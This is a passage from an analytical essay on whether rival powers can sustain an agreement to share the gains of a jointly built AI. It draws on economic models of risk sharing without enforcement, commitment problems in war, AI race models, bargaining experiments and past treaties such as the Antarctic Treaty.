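The agreement loses surprisingly little value if the leader's chance of winning reaches 95 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, the agreement was worth more than nine times as much to each principal at signing as a race, which they valued at 100 units. But if the winner becomes certain, the leader can demand everything, and the agreement was worth no more at signing than a race. The leader might also bargain for more than the minimum it needs to stay, which would leave less insurance whatever the size of the lead.

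### Sharing risk without an enforcer

Economists have studied a similar problem in villages and families, where people help each other through bad times without a court forcing them to. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, models two people whose incomes vary from one round to the next. Someone who is rich now helps because they are "sure to be poor again sometime in the future" and will then want help. Only the person who is currently rich is ever tempted to refuse, and if either refuses, they stop helping each other for good.

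In one of Kocherlakota's examples, one of two people receives an income of 1 in each round and the other receives nothing, with equal odds for each person. Both have square-root utility and care half as much about each round as about the one before. If they always share equally, whoever is rich now can expect a total utility of about 1.41. Keeping everything now and getting no help later gives 1.5, so the rich person would do better to abandon equal sharing. A less equal split can last. If whoever is rich keeps 0.64 and gives away 0.36, the rich person's expected total is exactly 1.5, so they do no worse by sharing.

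Equal sharing would work if the parties cared at least 0.59 times as much about each round as about the one before. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) finds more generally that sufficiently patient people should end up sharing risk fully, while less patient people do best with partial sharing.

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, work out how the best informal insurance arrangement changes over time when either party can leave. In each situation, there is a range of terms under which both parties would rather stay than leave. If the current terms are within that range, they don't change. If they are outside it, they move to the nearest end, which gives the party that would otherwise leave just enough to stay.

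The ranges from the earlier race, in which each principal would lose 0.1 of the pie by fighting, give a rough illustration. A and B start with even odds and an equal split. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, A's range becomes 0.6 to 0.8, so its share rises to 0.6. If the odds then return to even, A's range is again 0.4 to 0.6, and A keeps its 0.6. A's share drops to 0.4 only if its chance falls to 0.3, where the range is 0.2 to 0.4. Ligon and colleagues' ranges also take into account how much each party expects to gain from future help.

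Letting A keep its larger share after it loses its lead helps the agreement, because a leader that expects to keep some of its gains will settle for less while it is strong. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000) find the same pattern in *The dynamics of political compromise*, where two political parties take turns in power. The ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it was even stronger earlier in the same spell in power. They also find that requiring a supermajority to restrain the ruling party can lead to less compromise, which might be a problem for an AI project that requires two-thirds votes on major decisions.

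When Ligon and colleagues tested their model on data from three Indian villages, it explained household consumption better than a model of full insurance did. It accounted for how consumption responded to changes in income, but it was worse at predicting each household's average consumption. Wealthier households consumed less than it predicted, which suggests that people in a strong position may not always claim everything they could.

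A threat to end all cooperation is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt both parties and they could agree to start again. Ligon and colleagues therefore suggest a different punishment, in which cooperation resumes on terms that leave the party that broke the agreement no better off than it would be with no agreement. These terms give the other party the most it can get, so it has no reason to soften them. B could punish A this way only while A still needed something from B, such as engineers or data.

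Larger projects also face the risk that several members will leave together. Bold points out in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that the usual theory assumes a whole group can coordinate but part of it can't. If three members of a ten-country AI project could take a copy of the model and continue without the others, the agreement would have to offer those three enough to keep them from leaving together, even if none of them would leave alone.

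### A lead that never reverses

In all these models, the strong eventually become weak again. A principal with a permanent advantage in AI would never need the other's help, so it would have no reason to help in the hope of being repaid.

The longer a lead tends to last, the more patient the parties must be. In Kocherlakota's example, the two parties' incomes were as likely to swap as not in each round, and equal sharing was possible if both cared at least 0.59 times as much about each round as about the one before. If the chance of a swap is only 10 per cent, the figure rises to 0.88, and at 1 per cent it is about 0.99. If the incomes never swap, equal sharing is impossible however patient the parties are.

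Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2010), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, reach a similar conclusion about governments. When whoever holds power is less likely to keep it, the parties can sustain a larger set of fully efficient arrangements, because each has more reason to compromise. They note that this contradicts the common view that a stable ruling group is better for the economy. For a shared AI, the result suggests that the principals should try to keep leads temporary, for instance by quickly giving each access to the other's improvements.

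When a lead is permanent, the weaker principal is protected only by what the leader would lose by leaving. In the two-period example where the AI would be worth 3 later, one principal rose to a 0.9 chance of winning, and each would lose 0.1 of the AI's later value in a collapse. The leader could therefore expect 0.8 of that value by leaving. An agreement that changed its terms no more than necessary would leave the other principal with 0.2, or 0.6 out of the 3. Earlier, that principal got nothing because the leader made the offer. The gain is modest, and it would disappear if the leader lost nothing by leaving.

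### The strains of commitment

In the economic models, the only question is whether a party could do better by leaving. Rawls raised a related worry in *A Theory of Justice*, where he argued that the imaginary parties behind the veil of ignorance have to consider what he called the strains of commitment. Because their choice is final and made in good faith, they should not agree to principles that they might find too hard to live with once they know their place in society.

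Rawls used this idea against the view that society should aim for the highest average utility. The people who did worst under that rule would have to accept poor lives so that others could have better ones, and he doubted that they could do so willingly. In the earlier choice between an agreement with utilities of 9 and 1 and one that gave both principals 4, the first has the higher average. But the strains of commitment are a reason to choose the second, because whoever ended up with 1 under the first might come to resent it and work against it.

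For a shared AI, some of the greatest strain would fall on the winner. Even a very unequal agreement might leave the weaker principal far better off than a collapse would, but the stronger one would have to keep handing over wealth, or a say in how the AI behaves, that it could probably take for itself. Its leaders might not be the people who signed, and voters might see the payments as a gift to a rival rather than as insurance they were lucky not to need. A government could therefore walk away even when its chance of winning is low enough that the model predicts it will stay.

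A principal can partly test for this before signing by asking whether it would still defend the terms if it had won. If it would not, its partner has little reason to rely on them. Agreeing to a smaller transfer may be better than agreeing to an equal split if the winner would honor only the smaller transfer.

### Terms that allow for change

A and B can also write terms that change with their relative strength. They might divide the benefits equally unless one principal becomes far stronger, and then give that principal only as much extra as it needs to stay in the agreement. In Taylor's model, as long as war destroys some of what is being divided, there is a split that both sides prefer to war after any shock, so terms that adjusted correctly would always prevent war. Such terms differ from bets between principals with different beliefs, which can shift influence over the AI even when neither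 has become stronger.

The main difficulty is measuring strength, which each principal has reason to exaggerate. They could use something easier to count, such as computing power or robots, but each would then have a reason to build more of it. Terms that follow strength more closely also provide less insurance. It seems best to keep the shares fixed over a wide range of odds and change them only when someone would otherwise leave the agreement.

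If an agreement has an expiry date, the parties don't need to foresee every change. Forethought suggests an initial agreement covering only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period. But this gives up part of the insurance, because the next terms will favour whoever is stronger by then.

Competing for a strong position at renewal can also be wasteful. Suppose that A and B share a pie of 1 equally now and will negotiate later over a pie of 3. If each would lose a tenth of the later pie in a collapse, and they divide the surplus from avoiding one equally, each principal's share of that pie will equal its chance of winning. Either can raise its chance from 0.5 to 0.6 by spending 0.2 beforehand, which brings it an extra 0.3 if the other does nothing, so both are tempted to spend. If both do, their chances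 stay equal and they have wasted 0.4 in total. If they had fixed an equal split for both periods, the spending would have gained them nothing, because a principal with a 0.6 chance of winning can expect only half of the later pie by leaving.

A final expiry date can cause trouble even earlier. In the last round, whoever is supposed to give can expect no future help in return. If the other principal foresees a refusal, it has less reason to give in the round before, and cooperation can unravel back to the start. Ligon and colleagues point out that this need not happen if breaking the agreement brings a direct penalty as well as the loss of future help.

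Reviewing the agreement in stages lowers the stakes of each negotiation, but the principals still have a reason to race if an early advantage lasts through all of them. If the old terms lapse when a review fails, the stronger principal can wait for the deadline and demand more. If the old terms stay in force until both principals agree to change them, the stronger principal can improve its share only by making a believable threat to leave. The principals could then correct mistakes at each review without reopening the whole division.

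A and B could also increase the penalty for leaving. Forethought suggests that each might install AI systems that would damage its own country if it broke the agreement, and let the other inspect them. If one principal were certain to win, it would keep to an equal split only if the damage destroyed at least half of what it could take by leaving. Few governments would agree to this, and an inspector might struggle to confirm that such a system would act. The two could instead build an impartial, AI-controlled force to enforce the terms, but they would have to trust that neither could capture it.

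An agreement can be worth signing even if it might not last. Suppose Forethought's two powers agree to an equal split while the odds are even, but think there is a 50 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse before they have divided anything and return them to the original gamble. Each would still value the agreement at about 700 units, seven times as much as racing from the start. But if they expected the collapse to be violent, they might be better off without an agreement.

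## Does better forecasting of the gains make breakdown more likely?

Public news can prevent mutual insurance if it arrives before the parties have agreed to it. Suppose one farmer's land produces a crop only in wet years and a neighbour's only in dry years. If neither can predict the weather, both gain by agreeing to share whatever grows. If a reliable forecast of rain comes out before they agree, the first farmer has no reason to share, so the neighbour gets nothing, even though the forecast hasn't changed the size of the harvest.

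Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) asked how much a community should pay to learn the future. In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 or 80 later, and people can trade claims on future corn. Publicly announcing the outcome in advance would be worth nothing to them, because the prices of the claims would adjust and everyone would eat the same corn as before. But someone who secretly learned that 200 units were coming could sell their claims on corn in the 80-unit outcome, which were about to become worthless, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. Individuals may therefore spend heavily on forecasts that do nothing for the community.

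These traders all face the same risk, so a public forecast doesn't harm them either. It harms the two farmers because they face opposite risks, as principals A and B do in a race.

A public forecast is more useful when people have time to act on it. In a second version of the example, everyone can give up one unit of corn now to produce 2.5 more units later, but only if the outcome they prepared for occurs. Without a forecast, they all prepare for the bad outcome, in which corn is scarcer. If they learn that the good outcome is coming, they switch and get 2.5 extra units instead of none. Similarly, with a forecast of which industries AI will transform, A and B could retrain workers and build factories in time.

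### How accurate must a forecast be to break a deal?

In Forethought's race for 10,000 units, suppose the odds are even until a public forecast identifies the likely winner. The table shows what happens if the two powers haven't signed anything by then and split the remaining surplus equally. The last column gives the guaranteed amount that each power would have valued as much as these possible outcomes before it knew which power the forecast would identify.

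| Chance that the forecast is right | Surplus after the forecast | Favoured power's share | Other power's share | Value to each before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 70% | 9,353 | 5,308 | 4,692 | 4,990 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,590 |
| 99% | 879 | 9,560 | 440 | 2,050 |

A forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time cuts the surplus by more than a third, but each power loses only about 8 per cent of what it could have expected from an equal split. Unless the forecast is perfect, some deal still benefits both powers. If they had already signed a binding agreement, no forecast would change what they received.

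The two-period example gives a different result, because there the principal that rises can't commit to sharing the later pie. The pie was worth 1 now and 3 later, each principal could expect 1.6 by breaking immediately, and whoever rose would take the whole of the later pie. With no idea who would rise, each expected 2 by waiting. Now suppose a public forecast says that A will rise, and that it has a chance q of being right. B can get at most the whole of the present pie, plus the whole of the later pie if the forecast is wrong. Waiting is therefore worth at most

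1 + 3(1 − q) = 4 − 3q

to B. This is less than 1.6 if q is above 0.8, so B breaks the agreement.

If the forecast's accuracy, q, is no higher than 0.8, the agreement can survive, but B needs a larger share of the present pie to stay as q rises. B needs at least 0.1 of the pie if q is 0.5, 0.4 if q is 0.6, 0.7 if q is 0.7, and all of it if q is 0.8. Above 0.8, A can't offer enough to keep B, and the agreement breaks down. If q is 0.9, both principals end up with 1.6 instead of the 2 they had expected, so the forecast hurts even the principal it favours.

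How accurate a forecast must be to break the agreement depends on how much the AI will be worth later. If it were worth 30, a forecast that was right just over 62 per cent of the time would be enough. If it were worth 1.5 or less, even a perfect forecast would not break the agreement.

A small commitment from A is enough to remove the danger. Suppose B could rely on A to leave it a fifth of the later pie, which is what B would get if A demanded only what A needed to stay in the agreement. Then even if B were certain to decline, A could offer it 1 now and 0.6 later. That matches what B could get by breaking the agreement, so B would have no reason to leave, whatever the forecast.

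Better forecasts therefore shrink the gains from insurance whether or not the parties can commit to a deal, but they break the deal only if the parties can't commit. The exception is a perfect forecast when insurance was all the parties had to gain, because it leaves them no reason to make a deal. Both calculations also assume that everyone sees the forecast. If only B saw it, A would face the familiar problem of bargaining with someone who knew more.

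### Learning who benefits from a treaty

Economists who study climate treaties have asked whether countries cooperate better before or after they learn who will benefit. Na and Shin (1998) found that, in a model with three countries, learning first makes cooperation harder. Kolstad and Ulph later reached similar conclusions in slightly different models. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries.

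In these models, when any country cuts its pollution, every country benefits, including those outside the treaty. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider considers only itself. A treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

Suppose each unit of pollution avoided is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to a third. Cutting y units costs a country y²/2. If nobody knows which country is which, each expects a unit to be worth 2. All three join the agreement, and each cuts 6 units. Each expects a payoff of 18, and none expects to do better by leaving. Their total payoff is 54.

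If the countries know their benefits before they join, the country that benefits least gets a payoff of 0 from the full treaty, because its cuts cost it as much as it gains. It would get 10.5 by leaving. The other two can't sustain a treaty on their own, because the country with the middle benefit would get 9.5 inside it and 10 without a treaty. Cooperation collapses, and the total payoff falls to 29.

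Payments between the countries can fix this. The country that benefits most gets 36 from the full treaty and would get only 22.5 by leaving, so it can afford to pay the country that benefits least the 10.5 needed to keep it in. The total then returns to 54. Finus and Pintassilgo propose a general scheme of this kind, which gives every member what it could get by leaving, plus a share of any surplus.

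With these payments, learning can become an advantage. In the model, benefits vary more widely across countries as their number grows, and countries that differ greatly gain more from coordinating their cuts. Learning first and then making payments gives a higher total payoff than staying ignorant when there are ten or more countries, but a lower one when there are four to nine.

Whether learning helps also depends on what the countries learn. If they are uncertain about how large the benefit will be, but know it will be the same for everyone, learning always helps, because the treaty attracts the same number of members and they can choose better cuts. If they are uncertain about whose cuts will cost the most, and can't pay each other, they do best by joining before they learn and choosing their cuts afterwards.

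Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning*, conclude that the conditions under which ignorance helps are "rather the exception than the rule". Their conclusion comes from problems like climate change, where a country can benefit from a treaty without joining it. A country would have less reason to leave a shared AI project, because it might lose access to the system and face a stronger coalition of rivals.

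The harm from learning also differs from the Hirshleifer effect, in which information removes the chance to insure against a risk. The countries in the model are risk-neutral, so losing that chance would not hurt them. Instead, a treaty without payments fails because it requires too much of the country that benefits least. A and B could avoid this by negotiating an unequal division or agreeing on compensation, provided that the stronger one kept paying, as the countries in the model always do.

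### Learning during a conflict

Information can also make a fight more likely when one side knows more than the other. In the earlier one-offer example, publishing all of B's test results saved the deal, but publishing only part of the evidence may not. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) examines a country A that must make a single offer to a country B. B knows A's chance of winning a war, but A considers every chance from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Before making its offer, A receives one piece of good or bad news, and good news is more likely if A is strong.

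Such news could come from a skirmish, a spy or someone else's war. European countries sent military observers to the American Civil War, and many people treated the air battles over Lebanon in 1982 as a test of American and Soviet aircraft. Rival AI models' scores on a public benchmark could provide similar news.

Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of the pie by fighting. Without any news, A demands 0.9, and B refuses 80 per cent of the time. After good news, the risk of war falls to 67 per cent. After bad news, A lowers its demand to 0.7, but B is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even that, and the risk rises to 84 per cent. The bad news makes A less uncertain about its chances, but it also makes war more likely.

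Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk with news is 76 per cent, still lower than the risk without it. Fey's result is about what may happen after a particular piece of news. Bad news raises the risk of war if the two sides' combined costs of fighting are less than a quarter of the prize, and good news can raise it if those costs are more than three-quarters of the prize. For some costs, a given number of pieces of news will almost certainly leave the risk higher than no news would. But the risk falls towards zero in the very long run, when A has learned nearly everything.

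This may help explain why studies of past wars reach different conclusions. According to Fey, Ramsay (2008) found little evidence that what countries learn from battles ends wars, while Kaplow and Gartzke (2014) found preliminary support for the idea that less uncertainty means less conflict. If news sometimes makes peace more likely and sometimes less likely, a test of its average effect could easily miss both effects.

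Learning about an opponent can prolong a war when power is shifting. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combines private information with shifting power in one model. When private information is the only obstacle to peace, each side learns from fighting how strong the other is, which helps them settle. But if power is also shifting, a country may become more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong, and expand its war aims as a result. Wars can then become less likely to end in a settlement the longer they last.

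The two-period example shows how the same thing could happen to partners in an AI project. Suppose A and B at first put the chance that A will rise at 70 per cent. A can keep B in the agreement by giving it most of the present pie. If a year of joint testing then raises their estimate to 90 per cent, with everything else unchanged, B will leave, even though nobody has lied and the tests have worked as intended.

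### Learning who is ahead in a race

If A and B fail to agree, what they know also affects how dangerously they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of this. Each team starts with some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the amount it gave up determines the chance of a disaster.

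Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can increase when fierce rivals learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose complete safety would use up 1 unit of capability, and each team thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If both know that one team is 0.3 units ahead, the team behind gives up no capability for safety, because it has no other hope of winning. The leader can then give up only about 0.3 units without losing its lead, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader were at least 1 unit ahead, it could make its AI completely safe and still win.

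Their result depends on the assumption that the team with even a tiny lead always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state whose performance is d ahead of its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52 per cent chance of winning, but if m is 50, the same lead gives it more than a 99 per cent chance.

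In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a race between states, public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close drastically reduce safety to win. They find that the race is less dangerous when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a lead is highly decisive. When a small lead matters little, states gain too little from it to justify the risk of reducing safety.

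Ignorance of a rival's progress can encourage a state to hurry, as it did in the race for the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States pressed ahead partly because it was uncertain about the German programme, even though the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

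But learning that a rival is far behind isn't always reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap reduces the danger between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones.

Knowing how rivals intend to behave is different from knowing how capable they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that choose between speed and safety. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, a company that can convincingly commit to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Without such commitments, companies may keep racing even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because a disaster would affect them whether or not they took part.

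None of these models includes a negotiated division of the gains. They describe what would happen to A and B if talks failed. If public knowledge made a race more dangerous, both would have more to gain from a deal but would also suffer more if they failed to reach one.

### Is prolonged ambiguity the greater danger?

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether uncertainty or speed is the greater danger. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't judge their rivals' capabilities or intentions. A state may then assume the worst and arm itself, which alarms its rival. She points to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

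Kreps therefore argues that fast, visible progress could be safer than slow progress in secret. She doesn't expect governments to open their laboratories to each other, but they could follow published test results and the amount of computing power that developers use. Once AGI existed, it might also help rivals simulate a crisis and see how the other side would interpret a blockade or sanctions. She accepts that a state could suffer if it revealed its progress and its rival did not, and that governments might trust mistaken AI advice.

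In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the pace of competition is itself the danger. He notes that companies often give outside testers only days or weeks to examine a new model, but two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. Leading developers state in their own policies that they may relax their safeguards if their competitors do. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not anyone tries to speed it up.

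Kreps's argument conflicts with the case for shared ignorance less directly than it might seem to. The uncertainty she fears is mostly about what a rival has built and what it intends, which the rival knows and may hide. When neither side knows whom a joint AI will strengthen, neither has a secret about it for the other to misread. But evidence that reassured A about B's intentions might also show that B was about to pull ahead, so transparency could create a commitment problem while solving an information problem.

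### Which information helps, and when?

The effect of new information on principals considering a shared AI depends on what the information is about and whether they receive it before or after they sign.

| Information about | Before signing | After signing |
|---|---|---|
| Who will gain | Reduces the insurance they can agree on, and may prevent a deal if the winner can't commit | Does little harm if the terms are binding, but may make the weaker side leave early if they aren't |
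| What each principal is doing | Makes bluffing harder, but may encourage a close race if talks fail | Makes secret preparation and cheating harder |
| How risky the AI is | Helps if it shows that racing is more dangerous than sharing | Helps them choose a safer design or stop |

A forecast of who will gain is most likely to do harm if it arrives before the agreement is signed. Even then, it can help if ignorance was blocking the deal, as it did for the voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, or if only one side already had a forecast. After signing, a forecast gives both principals time to prepare their industries. But if the terms depend on goodwill, it also gives the principal likely to end up weaker a reason to leave while it still has some power.

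Information about what each principal is doing is most useful after signing. Inspections can show that both are keeping to the agreement, and in Debs and Monteiro's model, visible preparations are easier to deter than secret ones. Before signing, the same information can prevent a damaging bluff. The main danger is that two principals without a deal may learn that they are nearly tied in a race where a small lead is decisive.

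Evidence that a race would be dangerous can offset the effect of a forecast of who will gain. In the two-period example, each principal lost 0.1 of the remaining value by breaking the agreement. Suppose new safety research convinces both that they would each lose 0.25 in the resulting race. Breaking now would then be worth only 1 to B, no more than A could give it from the present pie. B would have no reason to break the agreement, however accurate the forecast that A would rise.

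Safety research could also make a deal harder to reach. If it convinced both principals that racing involved no losses, a forecast that was right just over two-thirds of the time would be enough to make B break off. If it showed that the shared AI itself was dangerous, the principals might have good reason not to build it. That would not be a breakdown if no division could leave both better off.

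The most promising order is for A and B to agree on shares before they know who will gain, monitor each other from the start, and choose the AI's design only once they know more about its risks. Countries could similarly join a climate treaty before learning whose cuts will cost the most, then choose the cuts with better information. The agreement still needs terms that the eventual winner will honour.

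In practice, A and B couldn't easily choose which kind of information to receive. A test showing that a model could run a factory without human help might also reveal how far its developer had got, which country would benefit most, and what could go wrong. Forethought suggests that advanced AI might make it possible to verify compliance without passing on compromising information. An inspector might then confirm that both principals were within their limits without publishing how they compared.

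The two could also agree not to commission forecasts of who would gain, but such a promise would be hard to keep because each would want to know whether to push for a quick signature or hold out for better terms. As in Hirshleifer's market for corn, a forecast that would leave both worse off if public could still be very valuable to whichever got it first.

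## What do experiments and past agreements show?

In theory, a visible power shift can ruin an agreement even when nobody has private information. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013) tested this in a laboratory bargaining game that varied private information and the commitment problem separately. The commitment problem sharply increased the number of wars, but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. One possible reason is that players who expect to lose ground already have a motive to fight, whatever they know about their opponent. Private information might still do harm when power is stable. Quek points out that historical cases are little help in testing this, because every international crisis involves private information and nobody can know all of it afterwards.

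Quek also tested remedies and found that wars became less common when players faced enforcement from outside, when they created it themselves, and when it arose unintentionally. Evidence from East Asian wars since 1900 also supported all three kinds of enforcement. Players sent costly signals much as the theory predicts, but the players who received them did not respond as predicted. Principals A and B might therefore do better to penalize leaving the agreement than to send each other costly signals.

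### When a longer future makes agreement harder

In Kocherlakota's model of shared incomes, agreements hold better when the parties will have to deal with each other for a long time. But if power moves permanently to one side, a longer future means the other side loses more from the shift.

Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested this with 72 students, who bargained in pairs over a pie worth 1 in each round. Player A offered B a share. If B refused, each lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole pie for that round and all later ones. Both players knew that A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from then on. Half the students played short games, in which each round had a 30 per cent chance of leading to another, and half played longer ones, in which the chance was 70 per cent.

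In the long games, refusing the first offer is worth about 2.13 to B. Accepting is worth only 1.56 even if A gives B the entire first pie, because A will offer very little later. The model therefore predicts that B will refuse every first offer. In the short games, refusing is worth only 0.8, and B should accept any offer of 0.73 or more. The table shows what the students did after they had some experience with the game.

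| First-round offers | Refused in short games | Refused in long games |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| Offers of at least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers could be due to chance, but the difference for generous offers is clear. The model is still only a rough guide. Students refused more than a third of the generous offers in the short games, and in the long games they accepted 39 per cent of the generous offers that they should have refused under the model. They also earned only about $20 each, and a government with its independence at stake might be far more cautious or far more desperate.

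*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two later experiments that measured players' emotional arousal through their skin. The results also supported the idea that changes in bargaining power lead people to reject offers.

Both players in Tingley's games always knew that A would grow stronger. The results therefore support the argument that a visible shift in power is dangerous, but they don't show whether hiding its direction would have kept the players in agreement.

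### Do people want to exploit an advantage?

The commitment problem assumes that whoever grows stronger will demand more. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley asked Americans about an island divided between the United States and another country. In the first survey, 1,372 people read that the other country would grow either slightly or much stronger, and that it was asking for a small part of the American territory. People were more likely to refuse if they read that it would grow much stronger. But this effect disappeared if the two countries were going to agree publicly to the new division, even though nothing would have forced the other country to keep its word.

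In a second survey, 1,388 people read that the United States had become stronger since the island was divided. Most did not want the country to take more of the island, even though they also read that many Americans were unhappy with the division. When Tingley removed that detail in a separate experiment, support for taking more territory disappeared. Some respondents explained that the country should keep its promises, or that being stronger did not make it right to take more.

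People therefore seem to expect other countries to exploit an advantage more readily than they want their own to. B's public might push to leave an agreement for fear of a betrayal that A's public would oppose. A public promise from A could calm that fear, but it would leave B exposed if A's leaders cared less about keeping it than A's voters did. The respondents were asked about an imaginary island and had nothing at stake. It is harder to be generous with an AI system that could decide a country's future.

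Laboratory evidence gives some support to this more hopeful view. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* describes an experiment in which a dissatisfied player could ignore a settlement and start a conflict, but people often kept to the settlement anyway. People may therefore be psychologically reluctant to break a promise, which the simplest models leave out. Nobody knows whether that reluctance would be strong enough to restrain a government with a decisive lead in AI.

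### Choosing an AI's rule from behind a veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment closest to the case of a shared AI. Its five online studies included 2,508 people. Each participant belonged to a group of four who harvested trees from fields of different quality, with help from an AI assistant. The participant decided whether the assistant should help whoever had the worst field or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with better fields. Some chose before they knew which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

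In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their position were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. The exception was a study that called the rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their effects in charts. So the way negotiators describe a rule may matter as much as what they know about their own prospects.

After the harvest, the researchers gave everyone a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The most informative cases are people who had benefited from their rule but would now do better under the other one. The second study, with 890 participants, gave these results:

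| Original choice | Kept it, if they had chosen without knowing their position | Kept it, if they had chosen knowing their position |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Two-thirds of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off were still willing to do so after landing in a good field. This is encouraging, because a principal that had gained most from a shared AI would face the same question, but a third did switch. The high total appealed much less to people who had landed in a poor field, which fits Rawls's doubts about whether the losers could accept a rule that maximises the average.

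The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Many people who knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help the worst-off simply because it benefited them, which gave them a reason to switch when they got a better field. The veil may have prevented selfish choices rather than made people more loyal to their choices. In the last two studies, Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how many people kept their choice. One of these was the study with unnamed principles, and in the other, participants knew that the rest of their group were computer programs.

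The other players were in fact programs in all five studies, and the second choice was hypothetical. One person chose the rule for everyone, and the assistant carried it out. Nobody had to bargain, and nobody could take control of the assistant after seeing the result. The studies therefore give some evidence about which rules people find acceptable, but very little about whether a powerful loser or winner would obey them.

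They also leave it unclear why ignorance helps. The insurance argument depends on a dislike of risk, but in the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil. Whether people mentioned fairness explained 51 per cent, though people gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. The largest harvesting bonus was also only £1.50, which few people would need to insure against losing, so fear of loss would probably matter more to governments than it did to the participants.

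### Uncertainty about who would win a war

States have much more at stake than students do, and their conflicts provide another test. In a 2016 study, Bas and Schub developed a measure of how hard it is to predict the outcome of a war when other states might join in. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary, *When Does War Transpire?*, the measure includes every state that might matter in a conflict and gives more weight to powerful ones. Uncertainty is highest when several states are equally strong, because any of them could change the result by joining one side.

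Bas and Schub compared this measure with records of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They accounted for whether the states were neighbours, allies or long-standing rivals, and how they were governed. When uncertainty across the international system rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th, the estimated probability of conflict fell from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent. The expected number of new conflicts each year fell from about 11 to fewer than 1.

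Both estimates show a fall, but the first is about 38 per cent and the second is more than 90 per cent. When Bas and Schub measured uncertainty within regions instead, the expected number of conflicts fell to about a quarter, but the effect on the probability of conflict was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. The measure is also based on how power is distributed rather than on what leaders believed, so a period with several strong states might have been peaceful for other reasons.

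The finding is most relevant to a race that could draw in other countries. If the United States and China were the only two powers that mattered, neither would have to guess whom a third would support. The finding is also about whether states start a conflict, and caution about fighting doesn't necessarily make them willing to build an AI together.

Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that certainty about an opponent's military characteristics promotes peace when the evidence justifies it. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the earlier finding, because a state can know its opponent's forces well and still be unable to predict who will join a war. Certainty becomes dangerous when leaders think their information is more precise than it is, which Schub finds most common when they lack combat experience or exclude their senior diplomats from the assessment. A government might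 therefore judge its AI prospects more accurately if it consulted people outside its own laboratories.

### Three treaties and a moving prize

International agreements cover longer periods than experiments, but the famous ones are a biased sample, because failed negotiations leave no treaty to study and agreements that collapse early are easily forgotten. With a shared AI, equally uncertain parties could sign a deal and then discover that one of them had won nearly everything. That did not happen with the Antarctic Treaty, the rules for mining the deep seabed or the satellite organisation Intelsat.

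Seven of the twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own. Nobody knew what resources lay under the ice or who would be able to reach them. The treaty left ownership undecided and stopped countries from making new claims or strengthening old ones while it was in force. It also banned military bases and weapons tests, and let the main parties inspect each other's stations.

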